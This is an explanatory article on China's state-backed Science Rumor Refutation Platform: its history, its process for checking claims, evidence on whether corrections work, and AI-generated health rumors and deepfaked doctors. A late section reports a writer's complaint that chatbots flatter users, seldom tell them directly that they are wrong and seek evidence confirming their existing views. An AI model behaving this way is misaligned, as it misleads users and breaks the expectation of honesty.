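# China's Science Rumor Refutation Platform and AI-generated misinformation

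## What the platform is and who runs it

The Science Rumor Refutation Platform (科学辟谣, "science refuting rumors") is a Chinese state-backed service that collects false claims about science and health and publishes experts' corrections for the public. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official national body of scientists' societies, leads it together with three government bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guides it. The platform opened in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so its organizers built it to counter ordinary rumors and began addressing AI-generated ones later.

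CAST's list of the ten leading science rumors of 2021, printed in Science and Technology Daily (2022), includes typical examples of everyday hearsay. One rumor was that food labeled "0 sucrose" contains no sugar. According to the correction, such food may have no added sucrose but still contain glucose, maltose or fructose. Another was that toothpaste with lactoferrin, a milk protein, kills *Helicobacter pylori*. The bacterium lives mainly in the stomach, which brushing does not reach, and doctors treat it with drugs. A third was the saying that pregnancy makes a woman stupid for three years. The correction attributed new mothers' mistakes to stress and poor sleep. It also called the saying disrespectful to women, which is more a moral judgment than a scientific finding.

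Claims like these find a large audience. *新修订《科普法》视域下虚假错误信息的协同治理机制研究* (Wu, Cheng and Zhao, 2025), a study of how Chinese law deals with false science information, cites research that ties people's ability to spot such information to their scientific literacy. China Daily's *Govt intensifies fight against sci-tech misinformation* (2025) cites a legislative official's figures that 14.14 percent of people in China are scientifically literate by the official measure, but only 4.45 percent of those aged 60 to 69. In the same article, CAST official Gu Yanfeng promised older people more material on disease prevention, diet and health.

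### CAST and its partners

CAST is a "people's organization", the Chinese term for a body through which the Communist Party keeps in touch with a particular part of society, in this case scientists and engineers. It is neither a ministry nor an independent charity. The party's Secretariat leads it directly, and it has seats in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national advisory assembly. CAST describes itself as a bridge linking the party and government with people who work in science. It sits above roughly two hundred national societies, each for a discipline or profession, and a network of provincial and local associations.

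CAST can reach a specialist on almost any subject through its member societies, and a correction from a professional society carries a different kind of authority from a censor's. According to Gu, CAST and six national societies published nine series of rumor lists in 2024. CAST itself cannot delete posts or fine the people who write them, because those powers belong to regulators and the police.

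CAST has had the job of explaining science to the public since September 1958, when a federation of scientific societies merged with a national association for popularizing science to form it. The Science Popularization Law of 2002, revised in 2024, gives it a leading part in this work. It runs exhibitions, training and a general science information service, 科普中国, whose name China Daily translates as China Science Communication. In late August 2026, China Daily's *China launches science month to boost innovation knowledge* (2026) reported that CAST and 34 government departments and organizations would jointly run a National Science Popularization Month starting on September 1. Rumor correction is a small part of this program. Officials regard it as science education for people who have already heard a wrong answer, such as the claim that sour fruit is necessarily rich in vitamin C.

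The best evidence for the launch date is Wang's (2019) column in the state-run China Daily, *Online platform to help check the spread of scientific rumors*. Published on Wednesday, September 4, it says the platform opened in Beijing "on Saturday", which would be August 31, 2019. A photo caption in the same newspaper that December also places the launch in August, and Gu dates CAST's work on a national platform to 2019, but Wang is the only source for the exact day.

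Wang named three of the sponsors, and Wu and colleagues give all four:

- CAST
- the National Health Commission, the health ministry
- the Ministry of Emergency Management, which handles disasters and industrial accidents
- the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices food safety and advertising

Wu and colleagues end their list of sponsors with 等, which can mean "and others" or simply close a list, so there may be more sponsors. The three government bodies match the subjects on which Wang thought rumors most needed checking, including food, health and natural disasters. Wu and colleagues add that national societies, established media, other organizations and individual scientists built the platform jointly with the sponsors. They list the CAC, which regulates the Chinese internet, separately as guiding the platform, but do not explain what the guidance consists of.

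The platform's sponsors also handle some rumors themselves. The National Health Commission, one of the sponsors, has a separate service on its website where people can submit doubtful health claims for checking. A correction from the Commission therefore may not come from the platform.

The service has no settled English name. The December 2019 caption in *New media drive growth of scientific knowledge* (Zhang, 2019) uses the name "China Facts". Neither Wang's column nor China Daily's own January 2025 report uses that name, and the report refers only to a national platform to counter scientific misinformation. "China Facts" looks like an early or informal label, while "Science Rumor Refutation Platform" is a plain English description of what the service does.

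### Forerunners, and a second platform with a similar job

Some accounts date the platform to 2018, probably through confusion with Piyao, the China Internet Joint Rumor-Refuting Platform (中国互联网联合辟谣平台), which opened on August 29, 2018. Both names contain the word 辟谣 (*piyao*), "to refute rumors", and the platforms launched almost exactly a year apart.

CAST was publishing corrections before either of them existed. At an event in Beijing on December 30, 2015, it announced a list of the year's ten "science" rumors, according to *定格精彩记忆 传播科学精神* (CAST science popularization department, 2016). One was that wind farms in Inner Mongolia had stolen Beijing's wind and so caused its smog. Another was that children's location-tracking watches give off a thousand times the radiation of a phone. Chen Junshi, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, discussed a third with the audience, that ham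 and bacon rank with arsenic as causes of cancer.

Beijing's municipal science association was already issuing monthly lists of rumors with a rumor platform run by the city's websites and an association of science journalists and editors. Their August 2015 list came out about two weeks after the chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin (Wenhui Daily, 2015). A WeChat message, supposedly from the American embassy, was warning people in Beijing and Tianjin to stay out of the rain because it might contain sodium cyanide from the site. According to the correction, sodium cyanide is a very poisonous solid that dissolves in water, but it does not exist as a gas under ordinary conditions and so could not drift away and fall as poisoned rain. The head of the same journalists' association spoke at CAST's event that December. The people and the format were in place by then, and the 2019 platform added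 a permanent national service backed by ministries.

Private and nonprofit groups had started even earlier. The Songshuhui Association of Science Communicators, a nonprofit, posted on the social network Weibo from August 2009, and Dingxiang Doctor, which has qualified professionals write and check its articles, followed in 2014, according to Zhang. By the end of 2019, Dingxiang Doctor had more than 4 million Weibo followers, and the science education brand Guokr had more than 9 million.

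Unlike the science platform, Piyao covers rumors of every kind and belongs to the internet regulator. *China launches official online rumor information platform* (2018), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes its structure at launch. The Internet Illegal Information Reporting Center hosts Piyao, and Xinhua's website operates it. The center sits under the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the name the CAC uses as a party body. Twenty-seven units guided Piyao at first, including the Central Party School and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and it had already absorbed more than 40 existing rumor-refuting platforms. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, took a harsher view in *China launches Piyao platform to crack down on online ‘rumours’*, treating the service as part of Beijing's effort to police the internet.

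By December 2025 a network of 104 units stood behind Piyao. Xu (2025), in *构建科普信息“防护网”意义何在*, an article by a researcher at a center of the national earthquake agency, gives its figures for 2024:

| Piyao in 2024 | Official count |
|---|---|
| Rumor reports received from internet users | 14,700 |
| Rumor samples and refutation records gathered | over 7,000 |
| Rumor-refuting articles collected | over 21,000 |

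These official totals measure activity, not how many people saw a correction or believed it. Xinhua's *China opens new channels alerting public about online rumors* (2020) reported that Piyao received more than 30,000 reports from the public in its first two years, or about 15,000 a year. By that count, people were reporting rumors at about the same rate in 2024 as at the beginning, although Piyao had since launched mobile apps and mini-programs inside WeChat, Alipay and Baidu, and the number of units behind it had grown well beyond the original 27. The article counts are harder to compare because the 2020 figure, over 9,000, covers articles Piyao had published, while the 2024 figure covers articles it had collected.

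Piyao's mobile channels changed their name to 全国网络辟谣 (roughly "National Online Rumor Refutation") on June 16, 2026, according to an editors' notice in Sina's *更名官宣* (2026). A search for the old name still finds them.

The two platforms cover some of the same subjects. On December 9, 2025, Piyao denied that "poor-quality electricity" makes electric cars catch fire and that the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, sterilizes people. The science platform could have published either denial. A report that "China's rumor platform" has corrected something may refer to either service, and figures for one don't apply to the other.

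### What "rumor" means

In English, a rumor is an unconfirmed story that may turn out to be true. The usual Chinese word, 谣言 (*yaoyan*), leans further toward falsehood. According to *谣言满天飞* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the Renmin University of China Library, the Chinese word has negative connotations and appears with words like "false" and "malicious". In its narrow sense it means a false claim, and only in its broad sense does it match the neutral English term. Both of the 2015 lists used a milder word, 流言 (*liuyan*), which is closer to "hearsay". CAST's list for 2021 used 谣言.

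Chinese officials use "rumor" both for claims that experts have shown to be wrong and for claims that no authority has yet confirmed. Global Voices' *‘Fake news’ is in the eye of the beholder* (2018), a critical report from an international network of writers, went further and said that any information from outside official government channels can count as a rumor. The best-known case came four months after the science platform opened. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist in Wuhan, told former classmates in a WeChat group about seven cases of SARS linked to a seafood market, and the city's police punished him for spreading rumors. The disease was in fact Covid-19, a close relative of SARS, and Li was right that it was dangerous.

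The Chinese term 谣言 ("rumor") covers both misinformation and disinformation, which English distinguishes by intent. Disinformation is deliberately false, while misinformation includes honest mistakes. A grandmother who forwards bad advice about garlic and a company that invents a study to sell pills are both spreading 谣言.

The 2024 revision of the Science Popularization Law introduced a term that does make the distinction, 虚假错误信息 ("false and erroneous information"). Wu and colleagues translate it as "disinformation and misinformation". They explain that "false" usually refers to deliberate fabrication, such as doctored experimental data, while "erroneous" covers mistakes that come from limited or outdated knowledge, such as presenting an untested hypothesis as settled. They argue that science needs the second category more than other subjects do, because scientific knowledge changes and a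 claim that was respectable ten years ago may mislead people today.

None of these definitions settles who decides what is false. The Renmin slides raise this question by asking students whether to believe an eyewitness or the official media when the two disagree. They suggest judging only claims that can be checked at present, and using the current consensus of the relevant profession as the standard. Their example of a claim that can't be checked at present is that phone radiation raises the risk of brain tumors. The rule works well for claims about toothpaste and *Helicobacter*, and CAST and its societies are about as well placed as any body in China to say what a profession's consensus is. The rule works much less well in the first days of an epidemic, when there is no consensus and the person with the best information may be a doctor in a chat group.

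## How a claim is found, checked and refuted

The science platform's list of rumors for August 2026 included the claim that nobody can digest instant noodles within 32 hours. How the platform handled this claim is not public, but in January 2025 Gu, the CAST official, described the usual process to China Daily in four stages: detecting, identifying, evaluating and dispelling misinformation. The process can stall or go wrong at any stage.

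### Finding a claim and choosing it

A story about noodles is likely to start in a chat group or a short video, on a service that CAST doesn't run. When the platform opened, Wang said that the large internet companies would use AI to pick out scientific rumors, and the platform would monitor these and issue statements refuting them. Wang did not explain how this first filter works or how many rumors it misses. Presumably it works best on old claims, which it can match against earlier corrections, and worst on new ones.

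Private conversation is another likely gap. In *Systematic evaluation of COVID-19 related Internet health rumors*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) traced the origins of 127 rumors collected from seven refutation services, including the science platform. Fifty came from WeChat, including its private groups. Outsiders can't read those groups, so a member has to pass the claim on. In *Difference in Rumor Dissemination and Debunking Before and After the Relaxation*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) call this the bottom-up approach, in which the public sends in a doubtful claim, experts check it and an article gives the answer. In the top-down approach, officials put out information without waiting for anyone to ask. Piyao publishes a count of the reports it receives from the public, but Gu gave no such count for the science platform. She promised more effort to collect misinformation, and named fake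 doctors and people who sell drugs in livestreams as targets.

Someone then has to decide which claims experts should check. The revised Science Popularization Law requires government departments to correct false information that spreads widely and does serious social harm, a test that many trivial claims about noodles would not meet. In practice, about 35 percent of CAST's past corrections concerned health, and about 30 percent concerned food safety, diet and nutrition, according to undated CAST statistics in China National Radio's *“AI漫剧”成健康科普新形式，如何避免“伪科普”陷阱？* (November 2026). These figures cover only the claims editors chose to correct, and the mix of rumors in circulation may be quite different.

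### Expert assessment and the 24-hour claim

According to Wang, the platform had invited 516 experts from 14 fields, including nutrition, agricultural technology and aerospace, to act as scientific consultants by the time it launched. The figure dates from September 2019, and the invited experts may not all have worked regularly, so it is weak evidence of how many people check claims today.

Wu and colleagues think that experts in general have too little reason to help correct rumors, and that many lack experience of writing for the public. They suggest counting corrections toward promotion and performance reviews. If they are right, delays are likely at this stage, since a gastroenterologist with a full clinic has little to gain by interrupting it to check a claim about noodles.

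Experts can also disagree. Wu and colleagues checked the popular belief that hangnails come from a lack of vitamins. The science platform said the two are unrelated, while Youlai Doctor, a commercial medical site, said there was some connection. Chatbots also gave both answers. The comparison doesn't show which answer is right. Wu and colleagues blame the disagreement on the lack of a shared collection of agreed facts, and want the government to build one with scientists' help.

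A more serious error is to give a firm verdict too early. One of the 127 claims that Ge and colleagues gathered was "The mysterious virus has been confirmed as a new SARS virus," which at least one of the seven services had marked false. Like Li Wenliang's warning, the claim was nearly right, so a flat "false" was a poor answer. Ge and colleagues don't identify which service gave that verdict, so the science platform may not have been involved.

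In the platform's best-known promise, Gu told China Daily that it "is capable of responding to public rumors within 24 hours." That describes what the platform can do at its best. Gu did not give an average response time, the share of cases that meet the target, or the point at which the 24 hours begin. If they begin when a company's filter flags a post, the rumor may already have circulated for a week. A day is enough to answer an old claim about noodles, because the science is settled and someone has probably written the answer before, but it may be too short for anyone to find the answer to a claim about a new disease.

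### Publication and reach

After the assessment, the expert's judgment becomes a short article, picture or video. The usual layout is two paragraphs, headed "rumor" and "refutation". CAST then distributes the result through Science Popularization China (科普中国), its general science service. The platform's website is a section of that service's site. People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, also hosts a Science Popularization China channel with a column for science refutations.

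The monthly lists reach more readers because local media copy them. Fuzhou News (2026), in *泥石流过去就没事了？*, ran the August list on September 9 and credited both the science platform and Piyao's mobile channels. A claim that appeared on August 1 would have been 39 days old by then. This delay hardly matters for a claim about noodles, but the same list also addressed the belief that the danger is over once a mudslide has passed. A mudslide in Jilong, Tibet, on August 26 had left 43 people dead and 519 missing by the site's count of September 6. The list came two weeks after the disaster, though the platform may well have published a separate warning sooner.

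Lists similar to CAST's cause some confusion. On July 31, 2026, Sina carried a "science" rumor list that included the belief that heatstroke strikes only on officially hot days. That was Beijing's own monthly list, so it doesn't show how quickly CAST works.

Gu also gives the main official figure for reach, which is 77 million views for the nine series of rumor lists from 2024, or about 8.6 million per series. No comparable figure for 2025 or 2026 seems to be available. China had 1.123 billion internet users in June 2025, according to Xu, so even if every view came from a different person, the lists would have reached less than 7 percent of them in a year. The true share is probably lower, since some people must have looked at more than one list. The view count appears to cover only the lists, so the platform's individual articles and videos may have added to the audience.

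A view means that a page opened or a video started. It doesn't show whether the person read to the end, believed the rumor beforehand, stopped believing it afterward, or forwarded it anyway. To measure belief, researchers have to ask people what they think before and after they read a correction, and preferably compare them with similar people who did not read it. To measure sharing, they have to track what people forward. Viewers are also self-selected, because users of Chinese refutation platforms still have to search for a correction themselves, as Lü, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *健康谣言的干预策略*, a review of ways to counter health rumors. Someone who searches for "instant noodles 32 hours rumor", for example, already has doubts.

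### One correction in detail

In November 2026 China National Radio published a correction with a named expert. The broadcaster, not the science platform, produced it, but it deals with a kind of food claim that is common on the platform's lists. A series of short AI-made videos warned that pumpkin contains cucurbitacin and that pumpkin baby food could kill an infant. Viewers commented that they had never known pumpkin was so poisonous and had forwarded the video to their families.

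The expert, Ruan Guangfeng, deputy director of a food and health information center called Kexin (科信), confirmed that cucurbitacin exists. It is an intensely bitter plant compound, and too much of it can cause nausea, vomiting and, in severe cases, poisoning. But growers have bred edible pumpkins to contain little of it, so the chance of poisoning from an overly bitter one is very low. The article concluded that ordinary pumpkin is safe. It added that pumpkins and ornamental bottle gourds belong to different genera and cannot interbreed, so bees can't "infect" a pumpkin with the poison, as the videos had claimed.

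Ruan took much the same approach to a second claim, that drying mulberries multiplies their nutrients by eight. Drying removes water, so the remaining nutrients are more concentrated, but their total amount does not rise, and some of the vitamin C and anthocyanins (the purple pigments) break down. He also questioned the videos' figure of 1,400 milligrams of anthocyanins per 100 grams, because it cannot be interpreted without knowing whether the sample was fresh or dried and how the laboratory measured the anthocyanins.

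The reasoning is clear, and a reader can look up Ruan and his center, but the evidence is harder to trace. Ruan cited no study, no measured level of cucurbitacin in pumpkins on sale and no count of poisonings to support "very low". He asked the makers of the mulberry video for the kind of detail that his own pumpkin answer lacks.

Other corrections vary in the evidence they cite. Science and Technology Daily (2019) printed several in the rumor-and-refutation layout that December. One, on the idea that a low-salt diet is unhealthy, states that adults need about 3 grams of salt a day, should eat no more than about 5 or 6, and eat 9 or 10. It credits the last figure to "research" without naming any. Another, on whether short-sightedness is curable, cites a notice that the National Health Commission and five other departments issued on March 26, 2019. Readers can look up the notice, but it restricts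 what advertisers may promise, so it is weak evidence about whether short-sightedness can be cured.

Yan, Liu and Zhou (2023), in *事实核查*, see this as a general difference between Chinese refutation and fact-checking. A fact-check is supposed to lay out the evidence and reasoning along with the verdict, while a refutation stresses the verdict.

It is also unclear whether the science platform marks changes to its own articles. Gu's four stages end when the platform has dispelled the rumor, and Gu described no step for revising a correction that turns out to be wrong. Copying makes the problem worse. Fuzhou News ran the August list as a single picture, with no text or links, so its copy would stay the same if CAST amended the original.

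### Whether corrections change minds

No study seems to have tested whether the science platform's corrections change what people believe or share. A study by Ge and colleagues used the platform only as a source of rumors and didn't show anyone the corrections. Trained researchers scored each rumor on points such as its author's expertise and its use of evidence. A high score meant that the rumor looked like sound health advice and could easily confuse people. Of the 127 rumors, only the claim that the flu drug oseltamivir and antibacterial drugs prevent Covid-19 scored at least 50 percent on all six measures.

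Liu and colleagues studied 672 later Covid-19 rumors from Piyao and the news app Toutiao, but did not code for audiences or effects because these were too complex to analyze. Wu and colleagues cite Wang Ming's 2023 comparison of refutation mechanisms in public emergencies to support the view that government-led joint refutation helps build an authoritative official system. This is a separate question from whether the public believes such a system. In their review of health-rumor research, Lü and colleagues concluded that the real-world effects of the various methods still needed assessment.

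The closest thing to a test is an online experiment that Yan and colleagues ran in March 2022 with 508 Chinese social media users. Participants saw eight headlines about international news, four true and four false. They rated each headline's accuracy and how likely they were to forward it, read a fact-check of about 180 characters, and then rated the headline again.

| Average rating | Before the fact-check | After |
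|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of false headlines (1 to 10) | 5.41 | 5.12 |
| Accuracy of true headlines (1 to 10) | 5.68 | 6.14 |
| Willingness to share false headlines (1 to 7) | 3.47 | 3.40 |
| Willingness to share true headlines (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 3.93 |

Belief in the false headlines fell only slightly, and the drop in willingness to share them was too small to distinguish from chance. The fact-checks increased belief in true headlines more than they reduced belief in false ones. Each fact-check ended with a plain verdict, yet participants who had just read it still classified only 60 to 64 percent of the headlines correctly. This suggests that publishing the right answer may not be enough.

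The finding may not apply to claims about noodles, though. People might hold opinions about food less firmly than opinions about foreign affairs, or more firmly if they have avoided noodles for years. Everyone in the experiment read a fact-check, so there was no control group, and participants gave their second rating straight after the first. The fact-checks carried the names of news outlets or commercial refutation services, and none came from CAST or a scientific society.

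That last difference could work in the platform's favor. *基于元分析的网络谣言辟谣效果影响因素研究* (2024), a meta-analysis of 38 papers with a combined sample of 29,718, found that who issued a correction had the strongest influence on its effect. In *辟谣信息对社交媒体用户错误信息持续影响效应（CIE）的影响*, Li, Zhang and Chen (2024) asked social media users about past corrections to learn why false beliefs linger. The speed of the response mattered, but less than its source and the reader's motives and ability to understand it. Yan and colleagues, however, found that professional checkers were no better than ordinary users at reducing belief in false headlines. These findings can both be true, because professional journalists don't have the same expertise as, for example, a professor of nutrition. The value of CAST's experts therefore remains a reasonable guess.

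The layout may matter too. In *真相为何跑不赢谣言？*, a commentary for the state-run Guangming Online, Wang Dapeng (2026) argues that a correction which repeats the rumor makes it more familiar, and that people tend to take familiar claims as true. He also warns that corrections can backfire on people with an emotional stake. For example, an old man who buys a useless supplement may value the saleswoman's company and hear "this is a rumor" as an attack on his judgment. The experiment gives little support to the stronger worry that corrections increase belief in a rumor, since participants saw each false headline before its correction and their average belief in it still fell.

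Lü and colleagues describe a remedy called the truth sandwich: stating the fact, then the error, then the fact again. In one study they cite, putting the fact only at the end worked just as well. The platform usually gives the rumor first and the refutation second, which by that standard is probably fine as long as the refutation ends with a clear statement of what is true.

Wang Dapeng would rather teach people to spot common tricks, such as invented experts and stories in place of data, before they encounter a rumor. Lü and colleagues report that five short videos of this kind made viewers better at recognizing manipulation and deciding what to share, but say the effect on health rumors needs more evidence.

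## AI-generated rumors, deepfakes and chatbot errors

People can spread rumors without AI, such as the claim that instant noodles take 32 hours to digest. But generative AI, which produces text, pictures and video on request, makes it much easier to produce such rumors in bulk and add convincing footage. It also lets salespeople imitate a doctor whom viewers already trust. Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers too, and users pass them on believing they are true.

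Liu Aiqi, a science writer with more than a million followers, worked for two and a half years at Science Popularization China, the CAST service whose website houses the science platform, and ran its refutation section for part of that time. In *从清华毕业做科普10年，我如何对抗AI* (2026), he recalls that rumors became more common once AI arrived and that family chat groups filled up with long, nonsensical messages about what "AI says". The health rumors his mother-in-law posted gave him material for corrections.

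He gives no figures, and anyone who works on rumors all day will notice a lot of them. He has since left the job, so he has little reason to defend CAST's record, but he fears that AI will replace writers, so he may not be neutral about AI. Piyao, the general rumor platform, gave a similar picture in *利用AI造谣扰乱视听* (2025), its review of February 2025. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had just become famous, and the review put AI first among the month's main sources of rumors. One example was services that claimed to predict lottery numbers with AI. The national sports lottery replied that no AI can do that, however powerful.

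### The June 2025 joint release

CAST's best-documented action against AI-generated rumors came in June 2025, at the China Internet Civilization Conference in Hefei. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025) reports that the CAC and CAST jointly released a batch of typical cases there as a reference for future regulation. A summary from the regulatory news service MLex, *China unveils typical cases of cross-agency efforts to combat AI-generated rumors* (2025), names the regulator's side more precisely as the CAC-affiliated center for reporting illegal and harmful information, apparently the same center that hosts Piyao. Neither account mentions the science platform.

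MLex lists the subjects as false earthquake reports, invented data presented as professional reports, distorted government policies, and stories that discredited city managers and market regulators. Only some of these are scientific questions. CAST can find a seismologist or a statistician, but a professor has no special knowledge of local policy, such as whether Guangzhou has banned food delivery.

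In the case closest to CAST's own field, several self-published accounts claimed in February 2025 that mortality among people born in the 1980s had reached 5.2 percent by 2024, or about one person in 20, and that this generation was dying faster than people born in the 1970s. They cited the Seventh National Census, but China took that census in 2020, so it can't show how many people had died by 2024. A Shanghai fact-checking platform pointed this out on February 18. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the 5.2 percent figure had probably come from an AI calculation error.

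The phrase "mortality rate" should have raised doubts too, because it usually refers to deaths in a single year. At 5.2 percent a year, half of the generation would be dead within about 13 years, a rate far too high for people in their thirties and forties. The claim is only worth checking if 5.2 percent means the share of the generation that had died so far. Even then, the Shanghai platform's answer, as Sixth Tone describes it, shows only that the census could not support the figure, and doesn't give the correct one. Sixth Tone also doesn't explain what the AI model calculated or which data it used, so readers can't check CCTV's explanation.

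Police traced the claim to three people, surnamed Xia, Yin and Zhu, detained them, and warned six others who had spread it. In its document on the case, the CAC blamed flawed AI output and cautioned users against relying on it without checking. That describes an honest mistake, which is hard to reconcile with detention. Sixth Tone doesn't report whether the three knew the number was false.

The other two cases in Sixth Tone's account look more commercial. After Guangzhou restricted electric bicycles in December 2023, a group in Sichuan led by someone surnamed Yang hired part-time workers and mass-produced AI-written articles claiming that the city would be the first to ban food delivery. Delivery workers feared for their jobs, and police opened a criminal investigation. Sixth Tone doesn't say who first refuted the story. The other story claimed that a 65-year-old fruit vendor in Jinan faced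 a fine of more than 1.4 million yuan (about $195,000) for trading without a license. Local internet authorities and police found no record of the case and traced the story to a media company in Changsha, where police detained two employees for three days.

On this evidence, CAST was publicizing corrections that other people had made. The Shanghai platform had answered the mortality claim in February, about four months before the conference. Repeating the answer in June may well have helped people who had missed it, but it doesn't show that CAST can find or refute an AI-generated rumor quickly. Investigators had also found the people responsible in all three cases, so the selection probably makes the system look more effective than it is.

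### Fake doctors

Zhang Wenhong is an infectious-disease doctor in Shanghai who became famous during the pandemic for explaining Covid-19 in plain language. According to Wu and colleagues, self-published accounts used deepfakes of him to give health advice and sell products, and older people fell for them. They don't say when this happened, what the products were, how many people bought them or who exposed the videos.

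They do offer an explanation of why such videos work, based on the elaboration likelihood model from psychology. In this model, people judge a message either by thinking through its content or by using shortcuts, such as whether the speaker is an authority. Chatbots' invented facts make the content harder to judge, particularly when the science is complicated, and deepfakes make the speaker's apparent identity an unreliable shortcut.

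Fake experts are an awkward problem for a service that relies on real ones. The 2024 meta-analysis found that the source of a correction has the strongest influence on its effect, so a fake professor presumably benefits from the same trust as a real one. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar quoted in *AI乱象治理*, an article on the news site Huanqiu, says that viewers who hear science in a cloned celebrity voice may give it more authority than it deserves, even when nobody is selling anything.

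Correcting scientific claims doesn't solve the problem of impersonation, because a fake video of Zhang could give sensible advice about washing hands. Zhang himself is best placed to expose such a video. *AI造谣正在“以假乱真”* (2026), from Piyao's mobile channels, describes a similar case. A 72-year-old bought a product after watching a "medical expert" explain its benefits, and learned that the video was a face-swap only after the sale, when the family produced a denial the real expert had already issued.

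The same article advises viewers to look for stiff faces and lips that don't match the voice. That advice may not stay useful. The article also mentions an actor who complained in February 2026 that a company had used an AI-altered version of an old video in an advertisement, and that the face, voice and lip movements all seemed real. AI-generated text is no easier to detect. Liu Aiqi cites experiments in which 905 adults read two short stories and guessed which one a human had written. They were right 40 percent of the time in one round and 52 percent in the other, no better than chance. The experiments used stories, but people probably do no better with health advice.

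Piyao also suggests checking whether the expert's employer or own account mentions the product. This seems sounder because it doesn't depend on how good the fake is, but it only helps viewers who are suspicious enough to check.

### The cases of 2026

On November 24, 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published a notice, reprinted by Science and Technology Daily, describing ten cases of people who had used AI to invent or spread rumors. Police said the motive in eight of the cases was to attract attention and followers. Most of the cases had little to do with science, including rumors of a collapsing glass bridge, a flooded night market and a student's exam papers being swapped.

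Two of the cases involved health or food. In one, a person surnamed Cao used AI to write that norovirus, a stomach virus, had struck Fujian, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Hubei again in mid-March, closing schools and leaving children with vomiting and diarrhea. Police said a check found no such outbreak. Refuting a claim like this requires local health and school records. A virologist's general knowledge is not enough, because norovirus does spread in schools and cause those symptoms.

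The other case was a video of a production line for "toxic artificial rice" in Hubei, which a person surnamed Shu had made with AI. Police in Xupu county, in neighboring Hunan, investigated it, according to *“人造毒大米”被辟谣*, a commentary on Huanqiu. The commentary traces the idea to a rumor from more than ten years ago that the rice in self-heating meals was plastic. That rumor has some basis in fact, since manufacturers do make "reconstituted rice" for self-heating meals and instant porridge by processing starchy food, sometimes with added ingredients, into grains that look like ordinary rice. Plastic doesn't soften when boiled, so anyone can test the claim by cooking the rice.

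An old correction can therefore still refute the scientific claim in a new AI video, but it can't explain where the factory footage came from, and many viewers treat that footage as the evidence. A good correction needs to show that the video was fake, which the police could do, and explain why plastic rice makes no sense, which a food scientist could do.

The AI-animated food videos of November 2026 are harder to refute because they are partly true. China National Radio, whose correction of the pumpkin and mulberry claims appears above, found several versions of a video in which pumpkin puts someone in intensive care. These versions leave out the conditions under which cucurbitacin becomes dangerous. In such videos, a child or an elderly mother typically falls ill, shops or hospitals appear to be hiding something, and a doctor or an alien reveals the supposed truth.

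In an interview with the broadcaster, Fudan University researcher Wang Fan blamed both the unreliable online material that AI draws on and creators who exaggerate to gain views. Ruan Guangfeng, the food-safety expert who answered the pumpkin claim, suggested that viewers ask who published a video, how its numbers were measured and under what conditions its warning applies. These questions are useful whether or not AI made the video.

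Hospitals have had to respond to false stories that use their names. Piyao's article describes a WeChat account that presented itself as the cell center of an academy of medical sciences and claimed to treat kidney disease with stem cells in partnership with a leading hospital. The account gave data on the treatment's effectiveness and described two patients' recoveries. The hospital called the police, and Shanghai investigators found that the partnership, data and patients were all made up. The writer had no medical training and had used AI to produce the account's article to steer patients to a clinic. In July 2026 Peking Union Medical College Hospital denied two more stories, one about nurses who paid patients' bills for ten years and one about an AI doctor that had operated alone on a patient with a rare disease.

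Industry bodies and regulators have also had to respond to AI-generated rumors. *利用AI炮制虚假信息* (2026), Piyao's May 2026 review, reports that the carmakers' association denied an AI-generated list of eight electric-car companies supposedly in trouble with regulators over software limits on batteries.

| AI-generated claim | Who checked or corrected it |
|---|---|
| 5.2 percent mortality among people born in the 1980s | Shanghai fact-checking platform, CCTV |
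| Fine for a Jinan fruit vendor | Local internet authorities and police |
| Norovirus outbreak in four provinces | Not named in the police notice |
| "Toxic rice" production line | Xupu county police |
| Poisonous pumpkin baby food | Ruan Guangfeng, on China National Radio |
| Stem-cell treatment for kidney disease | The hospital and Shanghai police |
| Surgery by an AI doctor | Peking Union Medical College Hospital |
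| Eight electric-car companies in trouble | The carmakers' association |

None of these accounts attributes a correction to the science platform. It may still have published its own answers, and the rice and pumpkin claims are typical of its subjects, but it would have been the wrong body to ask about many of the others. AI has made it much easier to fabricate a convincing story about an outbreak or a factory, so more of the work of refuting rumors is now finding out whether something happened, and CAST's experts have no particular advantage in doing that.

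### Wrong answers from chatbots

Wu and colleagues picked one refuted claim at random from the science platform and asked ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, several times with the same prompt to verify it. The chatbot gave inconsistent answers and cited different sources each time. Some of the sources were professional websites, but most were commercial ones, and the chatbot did not prioritize official platforms.

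They also compared answers to particular questions. On hangnails, the chatbot Zhipu Qingyan gave the same answer as the science platform, and ERNIE Bot gave the same answer as Youlai Doctor. When asked whether genetically modified food causes cancer, ERNIE Bot correctly answered that it does not, but added that eating it for a long time might cause genetic mutations, which could harm the fetus during pregnancy. The answer drew on Youlai Doctor, another health site and Tencent's news portal. China's agriculture ministry had already rejected this idea in 2022, explaining that genetically modified food doesn't build up in the body or change a person's genes.

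The test is a very weak measurement. It covers one claim and one chatbot, and Wu and colleagues identify neither the claim nor the number of attempts, so nobody can repeat it. Citing different sources also doesn't make a chatbot wrong, since several good websites might support the same answer. ERNIE Bot was a popular choice in 2024, but chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the result doesn't show how often a current one gets a health question wrong. To find that out, researchers would need to test several current models on many of the platform's refuted claims and have specialists grade the answers.

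Testers would also need to vary the wording of their questions. Liu Aiqi complains that chatbots flatter users by seldom telling them directly that they are wrong and by looking for evidence to support what they already think. Testers could detect this by asking a question once as a believer and once as a skeptic and comparing the answers, but not by repeating the same wording. Liu admits that models have improved far faster than he expected, but he still finds that they make up more as the science becomes more specialized.

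Many users don't know that chatbots invent things. The Beijing volunteer group Xiyang Zaichen (夕阳再晨), which teaches older people to use technology, had given more than 600 talks on AI by June 2026, with a total attendance of about 7,500. Its staff told Guiyang Evening News (2026) that very few older people had heard of AI "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's false statements presented with confidence. Most said AI was handy, and they used it mainly for entertainment, such as writing poems and editing photos. This is the staff's impression rather than a survey finding, but the group plans to include a section on hallucination in its teaching materials.

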